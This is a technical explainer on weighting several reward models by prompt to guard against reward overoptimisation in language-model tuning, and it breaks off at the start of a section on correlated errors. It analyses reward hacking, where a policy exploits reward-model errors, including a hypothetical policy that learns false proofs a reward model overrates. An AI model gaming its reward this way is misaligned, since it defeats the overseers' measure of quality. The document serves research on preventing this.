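# Prompt-Conditioned Bayesian Weighting of Reward Models as a Guard Against Reward Overoptimisation

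## Reward models, overoptimisation and ways of combining several scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good people would find the response. Developers use reward models to tune large language models after the initial training on text. Human judges are too slow and expensive to rate every response produced during tuning, so they rate a limited set. Developers then fit a reward model to those ratings and use it to score the rest. The language model being tuned is usually called the policy.

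A reward model's scores contain errors, and hard tuning pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. One defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they do not all overrate the same response. The simplest combinations treat every prompt alike. A more ambitious method uses Bayesian statistics to weight the reward models differently for each prompt, so that a model with a good record on mathematics counts for more when the prompt is a mathematics problem.

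### Training on pairwise preferences

Most reward models learn from comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt x and two responses, one of which an annotator preferred. Scoring each response separately would demand more of annotators, and Xiao and Zhu (2025) warn in their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* that different experts often give inconsistent scores to similar responses, which can degrade a model trained on those scores.

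The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking from paired comparisons, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(y₂ beats y₁ on prompt x) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The data are noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%.

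The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a number C(x) to all of a model's scores on prompt x leaves the fit to the data unchanged, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* Two reward models that fit the data equally well can therefore have different zero points, and the difference can vary from prompt to prompt. This hardly matters for a single reward model, but it matters a good deal when comparing one model's score with another's.

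### Three uses of the score

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model, and it leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. It looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far the tuned policy has moved from its starting point, the reference policy π_ref. It is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses drawn from the tuned policy, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A larger β keeps the tuned policy closer to π_ref.

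Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal by another road. Xiao and Zhu give the derivation. The best policy for the penalised objective has a closed form, π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula makes Z(x) cancel, because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ that contains the policy and no reward model:

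loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

The original DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons. Online DPO brings back the reward model to label new ones during training. At each step the current policy writes several responses, the reward model scores them, and the scores determine which response is preferred and which is rejected. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses as the pair. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 27.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark judged by a language model, before this training, 53.2% after offline DPO and 83.1% after online DPO. Using fresh responses also exposes the reward model to whatever the policy has most recently learned to write.

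Best-of-n and online DPO use only the order of the responses to one prompt, so a new way of combining reward models affects them only if it changes which response ranks highest or, for DPO, lowest. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. The free constant C(x) affects none of the three methods, because it does not change the order and Z(x) absorbs it in the closed form above.

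### Overoptimisation and how researchers measure it

Overoptimisation is the stage at which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Observing it requires a measure of true quality, but collecting enough human judgements at every step of tuning is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as true quality, a substitute that most later work has copied. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised the policy against one of the smaller models and scored the results with both that model and the gold model.

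The standard plot has KL distance on the horizontal axis and two curves. The learned reward climbs throughout. The reference reward climbs, flattens and, if the pressure goes on, comes down. For best-of-n there is a formula for the distance:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 16, this gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats. Distance grows slowly with n, so high optimisation pressure takes a lot of computing. An n of 1,000 corresponds to 5.9 nats, and the 12,500 responses per prompt that Coste and colleagues generated correspond to 8.4 nats. They used about 700 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors to generate and score that many responses for each of 1,000 prompts.

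Writing d for the square root of the KL distance, Gao and colleagues fitted the reference reward with

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)  
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants for a given reward model, and this β has nothing to do with the penalty weight above. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at d = α/β. Having chosen this form on data up to n = 1,000, the authors tested it at n = 60,000, a real prediction in advance. DPO-type training shows the same pattern even without a separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement-learning curve also fits win rates as judged by GPT-4.

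Part of the shortfall comes from selecting on noise. Suppose the learned score equals true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. Selecting high scores then favours responses with large positive errors as well as good responses, and each extra point of learned score brings only Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)) points of quality. With equal variances, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Under these assumptions, quality keeps rising, only more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so this kind of error cannot fully explain their result. One possibility is that errors grow in the unusual responses that strong optimisation reaches.

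*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-of-n formula for KL distance is an upper bound on the true distance. For a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other, the true distance never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely single response. For n = 16 that is 480δ, which is negligible for long free-form text but serious for one-word answers. The same KL distance can also reflect different amounts of optimisation under different methods. Reinforcement learning moves much further in KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, and Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods by KL distance.

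Newer work keeps the design and enlarges the models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reference reward model, learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and n up to 8,192. Their question was how much improvement a given quantity of preference data can support. In a simplified model where the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, they proved that

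gain ≤ s · √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. At the distance of best-of-16, the first term caps the gain at 1.92 standard deviations, however good the reward model. The second term holds for any use of the M comparisons, so an ensemble of reward models fitted to the same comparisons has the same ceiling as a single model. This ceiling comes from a simplified model in which a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Real reward models generalise to new text, so the ceiling does not strictly apply to them. The predicted shape still fitted their experiments well as M went from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model without label noise, R² was 0.992, and a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 0.990.

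A learned score can be misleading on its own. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tested three reward models with n up to 405. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave its selected responses the highest scores, but the reference reward model ranked those selections last. The reference can also be wrong because it is a reward model too. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reference model on the same data as the smaller models. They worried that the errors might be correlated, so they added a second judge that was not trained on those data.

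### Fixed rules for several scores

Suppose K reward models score the same response. With three models, the scores might be 9, 2 and 5. A fixed ensemble combines the scores by the same rule for every prompt.

| Rule | Formula | Result for 9, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | m = (1/K) Σ r_k | 5.33 |
| Median | middle value of r_1, …, r_K | 5 |
| Minimum | smallest of r_1, …, r_K | 2 |
| Mean minus variance penalty | m − λ · (1/K) Σ (r_k − m)² | 1.22 (λ = 0.5) |

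Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty, and found that λ = 0.5 worked best in best-of-n. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median and a penalty of one standard deviation, which gives 2.47 here. The minimum and the two penalties are conservative because they lower the reward when the members disagree. The mean does not adjust for disagreement, so a single member that wildly overrates a response can pull the average up.

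The weight of the variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores, because variance is in squared units. In the example, the combined score is 1.22, which is lower than any of the three models' scores. If all three scores are divided by ten, the same λ gives 0.49, equivalent to 4.92 on the original scale. A value of λ from one study therefore means little for reward models on another scale.

The rules lead to different choices. If three reward models score one response 9, 2 and 5 and a second response to the same prompt 5, 5 and 5, the mean selects the first response, the median ties, and the minimum and the variance penalty select the second. Subtracting 6 from every score the first reward model gives on this prompt doesn't change its Bradley–Terry loss, but the scores become 3, 2, 5 and −1, 5, 5. The mean still selects the first response by the same margin. The minimum and the variance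 penalty now select it too, although each reward model's preferences are unchanged. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by adding a small training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero, which gives the reward models a common zero.

### The proposal and where it comes from

Prompt-conditioned weighting replaces the fixed rule with

R(x, y) = Σ w_k(x) · r_k(x, y), with w_k(x) ≥ 0 and Σ w_k(x) = 1

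The weights depend on the prompt x and are the same for every response to it. The free constants therefore don't affect how the responses are ranked, because they add the same amount, Σ w_k(x) C_k(x), to every response's score. In the example, the response with 9, 2 and 5 beats the one with 5, 5 and 5 exactly when 4w₁ > 3w₂, so the ranking depends on how much weight the first model gets relative to the second on this prompt. The combined score also stays between the lowest and the highest member's score, so when every member's score for a response is too high, no choice of weights can correct the error.

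The suggestion to use Bayesian model averaging for reward models appears in the alignment chapter of Xiao and Zhu's textbook, which gives little detail. The chapter combines rewards as Σ w_k · r_k(x, y), where the weights are constants that do not depend on the prompt. It then says only that "one can make predictions using Bayesian model averaging" or train a fusion network to combine the predictions. Bayesian model averaging weights each model's prediction by the model's posterior probability, which is the probability that the model is the right one given the data. The book gives no formula for those probabilities and no experiment, and it refers readers to general works on optimisation and machine learning for details. This is still the case in the October 2026 edition. An earlier version of the chapter, in Xiao and Zhu's *Natural Language Processing* (2025), also multiplies the sum by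 1/K. This does not change the order of responses, but in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as making the KL penalty K times as heavy.

The scores 9, 2 and 5 come from an exercise in a study companion to the book, 1cademy's *Bayesian Model Averaging for Combining Reward Models*. In the exercise, three reward models disagree on an ambiguous query. The question is why posterior weights would work better than a simple average, which assumes that they would. Weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 give 7.1, and weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 give 3.6. Either could be better or worse than the simple average of 5.33, depending on which model is right about this query. An ordinary posterior probability cannot show which model that is, because it is one number per model for all prompts.

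*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) is the first close realisation of the proposal. It combines process reward models, which score a partial solution by the chance that it will end in a correct answer. The combined reward is Σ α_m(c) · r_m(c), where c is the problem together with the steps written so far, so the weights depend on part of the response as well as on the prompt. The scores are probabilities and share a zero, so this dependence does not bring back the problem of the free constants, as it would with Bradley–Terry scores. A second step makes the method more conservative by shifting weight towards the members with lower scores. The best-of-n test applies only light pressure (n = 16, or at most 1.84 nats), so a better choice among 16 candidates is weak evidence about what happens at 8 nats.

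### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

The smallest change from equal weighting is to fit one set of weights to data and use it for every prompt. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, found that weights derived from validation results had no clear advantage over a simple average. This comparison did not test weights that vary by prompt.

Comparing prompt-dependent with fixed weights tests whether w_k(x) does better than the best constant w_k. It might, because constant weights cannot favour each reward model in the areas where it is stronger. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) cites the benchmark RewardBench 2, where the top-ranked reward model overall beats the runner-up on mathematics and safety but loses to it on factuality.

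Whether to average reward models or pick one is a question of compute as much as accuracy. A router sends each input to a single reward model, in effect giving it a weight of one and the others zero. Wu and Lu's BayesianRouter chooses a model for each pair of responses in online DPO, so it needs one reward-model call where an ensemble of N needs N. It is Bayesian in how it handles uncertainty about which model to pick, and it does not average the models' scores. If such a router beats the plain mean of all the models, the reason may be that it uses the input, or simply that it stopped using a weak model.

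A fair test of whether prompt-conditioned Bayesian weights guard against overoptimisation would compare them with fixed weights, using the same reward models and the same data to fit both. It would track the reference reward to a KL distance at which the fixed-weight ensemble starts to fail. If the only baseline were an equal-weight mean, any improvement could come entirely from better constant weights rather than from varying them with the prompt.

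## Theory: when weights should depend on the prompt

### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging starts with a list of candidate models and the assumption that exactly one of them generated the data. Nobody knows which, so the prediction is an average over all of them. For models M₁, …, M_K and data D, the rules of probability give

p(new outcome | D) = Σ_k p(new outcome | M_k, D) · p(M_k | D)

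p(M_k | D) = p(M_k) · p(D | M_k) / Σ_l p(M_l) · p(D | M_l)

Here p(M_k) is the prior probability of model k, and p(D | M_k) is the probability of the data under model k, averaged over the model's free parameters. *Bayesian model averaging* (Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, 1999) presents the method as a remedy for overconfidence. An analyst who picks one model and treats it as the source of the data ignores the chance that the choice was wrong.

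For reward models the calculation is simpler, because a trained reward model has fixed parameters. If D consists of comparisons that none of the reward models trained on, p(D | M_k) is the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities that model k gives to the annotators' choices. Using fixed parameters also avoids the full calculation's known sensitivity to the prior on each model's parameters. *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) gives an example in which widening a prior's standard deviation from 10 to 100 divides the model's posterior probability by about ten, even though the prior was already practically flat over the data.

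The weights p(M_k | D) do not depend on the prompt x, and they concentrate on one model as data accumulate. Suppose one reward model typically assigns the annotator's choice a probability of 0.70 and another assigns it 0.686, a gap of 0.02 nats per comparison. Over 1,000 comparisons the gap adds up to 20 nats. With equal priors, the odds in favour of the first model are then e^20, or about 485 million to one, so the average effectively uses only that model.

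Noise alone can have much the same effect. If the difference between two models' log probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats per comparison, the total over 1,000 comparisons has a standard deviation of 9.5. Two equally good reward models would then have odds of 600 to one or more in half of all samples, in favour of whichever happened to fit the sample better. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) cites theoretical and empirical work on this problem, in which the posterior collapses onto one model even though several predict about equally well.

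Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, argues that this behaviour is correct and that people misuse the method. Minka calls it "soft model selection" because the weights express uncertainty about which model is true, and more data should remove that uncertainty. In the paper's example, a point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of three overlapping circles, and each circle is one classifier. An equal vote among the three is always right, but Bayesian model averaging moves its weight onto a single circle, and its accuracy gets worse as the training set grows. With enough data, this happens even when the error rates are as close as 20% and 19.99%.

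Computing the posterior separately for each kind of prompt makes the weights depend on the prompt, but within each category they still collapse onto one reward model as the category's data grow. *Revisiting Bayesian Model Averaging in the Era of Foundation Models* (Park, 2025) uses posteriors at the level of whole datasets to find which pre-trained models' features suit the task. That is a sensible use of a method that selects among models. Minka's remedy keeps Bayesian inference but changes the hypotheses, so that each candidate is a combination of models instead of a single model.

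### Stacking and gates

Stacking chooses the combination directly. Let p_k(i) be the probability that model k gives to held-out observation i. Stacking picks the constant weights that maximise

Σ_i log Σ_k w_k · p_k(i)

Stacking sums over models inside the logarithm for each observation, so a model that is second best overall keeps some weight if it is the best for part of the data. Bayesian model averaging with equal priors instead uses the sum Σ_k Π_i p_k(i), where each model is scored alone on all the observations.

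*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Outcomes fall evenly between −3 and 1. Model 1 puts 99% of its probability between −4 and 0, and model 2 puts 99% between 0 and 2. Model 1 therefore predicts better for three quarters of the outcomes, and its stacking weight is 0.755. Under Bayesian model averaging, the log odds in favour of model 1 grow by an average of 2.3 nats per observation, so after ten observations the odds are typically around ten billion to one. Roughly, a stacking weight estimates how often a model is the best of the candidates, while a posterior weight estimates the probability that it is true.

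These stacking weights are still constants. The standard way to make them vary is a gate, a small network that takes the input and returns the weights. It comes from the mixture of experts that Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, introduced. The gate computes a number g_k(x) for each expert and turns these numbers into weights that sum to one:

w_k(x) = exp(g_k(x)) / Σ_l exp(g_l(x))

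Jacobs and colleagues trained the gate and the experts together by minimising −log Σ_k w_k(x) · exp(−½‖d − o_k‖²), where d is the desired output and o_k the output of expert k. Under this error function each expert has to match the desired output by itself, and the experts specialise. They chose it over measuring the error of the experts' blended output, which couples the experts because each one learns to cancel the others' remaining errors. On a vowel-recognition task with 75 speakers, the gate used only two or three of the four or eight experts. The system reached 90% test accuracy, the same as ordinary networks, after about half as many passes through the data.

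Reward models are usually already trained, so only the gate needs fitting. Its natural objective is the stacking formula with w_k(x) in place of w_k.

### Hierarchical stacking

A gate with no restraint can fit noise. Hierarchical stacking, the method of Yao and colleagues, adds a prior that pulls the weights for different inputs towards a common average. Suppose prompts fall into categories j = 1, …, J. The method has a likelihood, a formula that turns unrestricted numbers α into weights, and a normal prior on those numbers:

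log posterior = Σ_i log Σ_k w_k(x_i) · p_k(i) + log prior + constant

w_jk = exp(α_jk) / Σ_l exp(α_jl), with α_jK = 0

α_jk ~ normal(mean μ_k, standard deviation τ_k)

The mean μ_k sets how much weight model k gets overall, and τ_k sets how far its weight in each category can depart from that mean. As τ_k goes to zero, every category gets the same weights, and the method reduces to ordinary stacking (full pooling). As τ_k goes to infinity, the prior has no effect, and each category's weights depend only on its own data (no pooling). Yao and colleagues also put priors on μ_k and τ_k, so the data determine the amount of pooling. They then average the weights over posterior samples instead of using the single most probable setting, which is useless because the density is infinite at τ_k = 0.

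For a given μ and τ, the result in each category is approximately a compromise,

α ≈ (α̂/λ² + μ/τ²) / (1/λ² + 1/τ²)

where α̂ is the no-pooling estimate and λ is its standard error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Take two reward models with μ = 0 and τ = 0.5, and a category whose own comparisons favour α̂ = 2, a weight of 0.88 on the first model. If the category has 25 comparisons and λ = 1, the compromise is α = 0.4 and the weight is 0.60. With 2,500 comparisons and λ = 0.1, the weight is 0.87.

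Yao and colleagues calculate p_k(i) by leaving out one observation at a time, with an approximation that avoids refitting each model. For reward models, the practical substitute is fresh comparisons that weren't used to train them. A public preference dataset may not qualify, since a downloaded reward model could have been trained on it and would then look more reliable than it is. The method also saves no computing at the time of use, because the averaged weights are never exactly zero and so every reward model has to score every response.

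### The version for preferences

For pairwise preferences, the outcome is the annotator's choice, and the combined prediction becomes

p(y beats y′ | x) = Σ_k w_k(x) · σ(r_k(x, y) − r_k(x, y′))

This is an average of probabilities, whereas a policy would normally train on the averaged reward Σ w_k(x) · r_k(x, y). The averaged probabilities may not even rank responses consistently. Suppose three equally weighted reward models score responses a, b and c as follows.

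| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Reward model 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Reward model 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The averaged probabilities that a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a are all 0.64. The mean reward is 3 for each of a, b, and c.

One way to avoid this problem is to score each response by its average probability of beating the other candidates. Another is to fit the weights directly to the averaged reward, with the likelihood σ(Σ_k w_k(x) · [r_k(x, y) − r_k(x, y′)]) and the same prior. The second option is closer to how the weights are used, but the theorems of Yao and colleagues would no longer apply, because they are about averages of probabilities.

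### How much varying weights can gain

The theorems measure performance by the expected log score, the average logarithm of the probability that a method gives to what actually happens. A model "wins" wherever its log score is the highest on the list. Let ρ be the share of cases won by the most frequent winner. The separation condition requires that, except in a fraction ε of cases, the winner leads every other model by at least L nats. Theorem 3 compares ordinary stacking with the best single model:

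gain ≥ max{L(1 − ρ)(1 − ε) − log K + error terms, 0}

Theorem 4 compares picking the winner for each input with ordinary stacking:

gain ≥ −log ρ + error terms

The error terms are of order e^(−L) + ε. Theorem 3 counts wins over combinations of input and outcome, while Theorem 4 counts them over inputs alone and needs a correspondingly stronger separation condition. Theorem 4 also assumes exact knowledge of which model wins on each input. If one model wins everywhere, ρ = 1 and the guaranteed gain from varying the weights is zero. If two models each win on half the inputs, the guaranteed gain is log 2 (0.693 nats) before the error terms.

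An example shows how much the error terms matter. Half the prompts are mathematics and half are chat. Reward model A gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.9 on mathematics and 0.6 on chat, and reward model B has these two probabilities swapped.

| Method | Mathematics | Chat | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B alone | 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.6 or 0.9 | −0.308 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.75 | 0.75 | log 0.75 = −0.288 |
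| Best model for each prompt | 0.9 | 0.9 | log 0.9 = −0.105 |

By symmetry, equal weights are the best fixed weights. Choosing the weights by prompt gains 0.182 nats over them, about a quarter of the 0.693 in the theorem's main term. The two models are too similar for the bound to be informative. L is log(0.9/0.6) = 0.405, so e^(−L) is 0.667, nearly as large as the main term.

The looseness arises because Yao and colleagues, in their proof, approximate the fixed-weight prediction by the winning model's contribution alone, here 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and omit the other model's 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Including it raises the fixed-weight score by log(0.75/0.45) = 0.511, which reduces the gain from 0.693 to its true value of 0.182. For two models that split the prompts evenly, with a constant lead of L, the exact gain is log 2 − log(1 + e^(−L)). This is close to 0.693 only if the losing model is badly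 wrong. If the losing model's probability were 0.01 instead of 0.6, the gain would be 0.682.

Preference data rarely allow such leads, because the labels are noisy. If annotators choose the generally preferred response 70% of the time, a perfect predictor has an average log score of −0.611 nats per comparison, which is only 0.082 higher than the −0.693 from assigning each response a probability of 50%. Better weights can gain more than this only where some reward model is confidently wrong.

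A better log score also need not change which response is chosen. In the worked example both reward models favour the annotator's choice on every prompt, so best-of-n would return the same answers under any weights, and the whole gain of 0.182 nats is in stated confidence. Weights affect the choice only when the reward models disagree about the order. Suppose that, on a mathematics prompt, A gives the better response a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.05. In score terms A favours it by 2.20 and B opposes it by 2.94, so the equal-weight mean picks the worse response. A weight above 0.573 on A reverses that. Hard optimisation finds the responses that one reward model overrates by a wide margin, whereas an average log score on held-out data mostly reflects ordinary pairs. A method could therefore improve the average log score and add little protection against overoptimisation.

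### Forecasting results and the risk of overfitting

Yao and colleagues tested hierarchical stacking on polls for the 2016 United States presidential election. They had eight forecasting models, seven of them versions of one polling model, and data from 50 states over 40 weeks. The weights varied by state. Each week they forecast the following week's polls, using only the last four weeks of data to fit the weights. Hierarchical stacking had the highest log score overall, followed by fully pooled stacking, no-pooling stacking and the single best model.

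The advantage was largest early in the year and shrank towards election day. More polls made the eight models better and more alike, so there was less to gain from weighting them. Hierarchical stacking did about as well as one set of national weights in states with few polls, and better in the others. No-pooling stacking did worst of the three weighting methods, although it did well late in the campaign in Florida and North Carolina, which had many polls. Fitting the weights to 60 days of data instead of four weeks gave a similar pattern. These results are encouraging for prompt-dependent weights, but the polls in this test were not chosen to make the forecasts look good.

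Another test shows what goes wrong without pooling. Yao and colleagues combined five regression models to predict which of 3,020 households in Bangladesh would switch to a neighbour's well after learning that their own contained arsenic. Only 7% of respondents had a high-school education or more, and the no-pooling weights for this group followed chance variation. Across the data, most no-pooling weights were close to zero or one. Over 50 random splits of the data, no-pooling stacking beat the single best model on log score but had the worst calibration of all the methods, a sign of overconfidence. Hierarchical stacking had the best log score and the best calibration.

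Lamirel, Moya and colleagues (2026) used the method in *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* to combine three models that estimate the mass and radius of stars, with weights that depend on temperature, surface gravity, composition and brightness. The average error on held-out stars was 3.5% for mass and 2.1% for radius, lower than for standard formulas and machine-learning baselines. The estimates were slightly low for cool dwarf stars. The researchers connect this with sparse training data, since 97% of the 488 stars were of two warmer types. All three models were trained on the same stars, so reweighting them cannot make up for the missing data.

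Prompts are harder to describe than states or stars, so overfitting is a greater risk. A gate for reward models usually takes as input a vector of a thousand or more numbers representing the prompt. Each prompt may have only one label, and a gate flexible enough to treat every prompt separately can maximise the stacking objective by giving all the weight to whichever reward model agreed most strongly with that label. It would then learn the annotators' mistakes along with their preferences.

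Yao and colleagues recommend using few features, no interactions between them, and a prior whose scale is proportional to √(1/M) for M features. For 1,024 independent features of unit variance, that means a scale of about 0.03 per feature. With a scale of 1, the log odds between two reward models would have a standard deviation of 32, so nearly every prompt would start with a weight close to zero or one.

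Even a few categories need a lot of data. With the spread of 0.3 nats assumed earlier, separating a true gap of 0.02 nats from zero by two standard errors takes (2 × 0.3/0.02)² = 900 comparisons per category, or 18,000 for twenty categories. This data requirement is one reason equal weights can beat estimated ones in practice.

### When the prompts or the responses change

Input-dependent weights have an advantage when the mix of prompts changes. In the example with reward models A and B, the best fixed weight on A is 5s − 2 when the share s of mathematics prompts is between 0.4 and 0.6, so it rises from 0.5 at 50% mathematics to 1 at 60%. Fixed weights fitted to one mix can therefore be badly wrong for another, whereas weights fitted by category stay correct because they are not averaged over the mix.

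Yao and colleagues state the conditions for this protection. They divide the inputs into x, the features that determine the weights, and z, everything else that the models use. The distribution of x may change freely, but the distributions of z given x and of outcomes given both must stay the same. For reward models, x describes the prompt and z includes the responses. Policy training is meant to change the responses to a given prompt, so the guarantee does not cover the shift that leads to overoptimisation.

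Weights that vary by prompt can even make overoptimisation worse, because concentrating the weight on the best model for each topic means the policy only has to exploit that model's errors. Suppose A has a weight of 0.9 on mathematics because of its record on ordinary solutions, and the policy then learns to produce a style of false proof that A overrates by 5 points. The error adds 4.5 points to the combined reward, compared with 2.5 under equal weights.

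In principle, the old comparisons could still be used if each were weighted by how likely the tuned policy is to write those responses, relative to the original policy. Both policies are known, so these probabilities are available, unlike in most cases where inputs change. But the reweighted data quickly become useless. For best-of-n sampling, reweighting single responses divides the effective number of observations by n²/(2n − 1), and reweighting independent pairs divides it by the square of that. At n = 16 the factor for pairs is 68, so 1,000 comparisons count as about 15. At n = 1,000 the factor is about 250,000, so they count as much less than one. The realistic alternative is to collect new labels on the current policy's responses and refit the weights.

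### Offsets and scales

The free constant C_k(x) in each reward model's scores cancels between two responses as long as the weights depend only on the prompt. If the weights depend on the response, the difference between two combined scores contains an extra term:

Σ_k C_k(x) · [w_k(x, y) − w_k(x, y′)]

Suppose one reward model's scores on some prompt are 10 points higher than another's because of an arbitrary offset left by training. If a rule gives the higher-scoring model a weight of 0.6 on one response and 0.4 on another, the first response gains 2 points over the second from the offset alone. Any scheme that weights reward models by their confidence in each response runs this risk. Subtracting each model's mean score over a common set of responses to the prompt removes the offset. So does choosing the weights once for each pair, as in Wu and Lu's BayesianRouter, where both scores in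 a comparison come from the same reward model.

A weight that depends only on the prompt does not remove the separate problem of scale. Multiplying a reward model's scores by five changes its fit to the data, because larger gaps between scores mean more confident predictions. A wide range of scores may reflect real knowledge, or just long training on a small dataset. Either way, a model's influence on the averaged reward depends on its weight times the spread of its scores. If model A's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and model B's have one of 5, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give them influences of 0.8 and 1.0, so B counts for more even though its weight is a quarter of A's.

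Averaging probabilities limits the damage, because σ maps a gap of 5 and a gap of 30 to nearly the same number, close to one. The problem arises when a developer fits weights to probabilities and then applies them to raw scores. The developer can fix this by rescaling each reward model on held-out comparisons, replacing r_k with a_k · r_k and choosing a_k so that predictions of 80% come true about 80% of the time. Dividing by the spread of scores within each prompt takes less work, but if a reward model correctly scores all the responses about equally, the division magnifies small random differences until they count as much as large differences in another model's scores.

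Fitting prompt-dependent weights directly to the averaged reward corrects part of the scale problem, because a model with inflated scores can receive a smaller weight. However, the weights then reflect both reliability and scale, so a model with a weight of 0.2 may be unreliable, or it may be reliable but produce large scores.

### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even if each estimate is unbiased, because the choice favours options with lucky errors. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. In their simplest example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction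 to some of the paper's other figures, confirmed that disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. It is therefore greatest when the responses are nearly equal in quality.

Their remedy is to put a prior on the true values and choose by posterior mean. The proof that it works takes two lines. Let D be all the evidence, q_i the true quality of response i, and m_i = E[q_i | D] its posterior mean. The chosen response i* depends only on D, so

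E[q_i* | D] = m_i*

The expected overstatement is zero for any number of candidates. The same holds for a policy trained against m, because the equation applies to every response the policy might learn to write.

If quality and error are both normal with variance 1, the response selected by best-of-16 sampling has an average score of 2.50 and an average quality of 1.25. The posterior mean of quality is half the score, so it also averages 1.25. But this correction depends on the prior. A developer who wrongly believes that quality has a variance of 4 will multiply scores by 0.8 and expect an average quality of 2.00, which is 0.75 too high.

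Therefore, if a Bayesian average of reward models keeps rising under optimisation while quality systematically falls, the average is not a correct posterior mean, and some part of the model or the prior is wrong. The result holds on average over the prior and the data, so a single bad run proves little. A gap between the average and quality that grows with n across many prompts is strong evidence of an error, though it does not identify the faulty assumption.

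A weighted average of reward-model scores is flawed because its weights sum to one, which prevents it from shrinking uncertain scores towards the average quality of responses, as a posterior mean does. Suppose response quality has variance 1, and two reward models with independent errors, each of variance 1, score a response 3 and 2 points above average. The posterior mean is 5/3, or about 1.67, which is below both scores, while every weighted average lies between 2 and 3. If the models shared part of their error, the posterior mean would be lower still.

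Shrinking every response's score by the same factor would not change which one wins, but the order can change when the errors are larger for unusual responses. Suppose both reward models score an unusual response 3 and an ordinary response 2, with an error variance of 4 for the unusual response and 1 for the ordinary one. The posterior means are then 1.00 and 1.33, so the ordinary response is the better choice. Any set of prompt-conditioned weights would still rank the unusual response first, because both reward models do.

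## Theory: what changes when reward models share errors

Averaging reward models reduces error because independent errors partly cancel. Reward models trained on the same comparisons, or started from the same language model, tend to make some of the same errors, and averaging doesn't remove those. Weights that vary by prompt can reduce these shared errors only to the extent that they are smaller in some models than in others.

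### An error model for correlated scores

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split the score that reward model k gives to response y into three parts:

r_k(x, y) = q(x, y) + b_k(x) + e_k(x, y)

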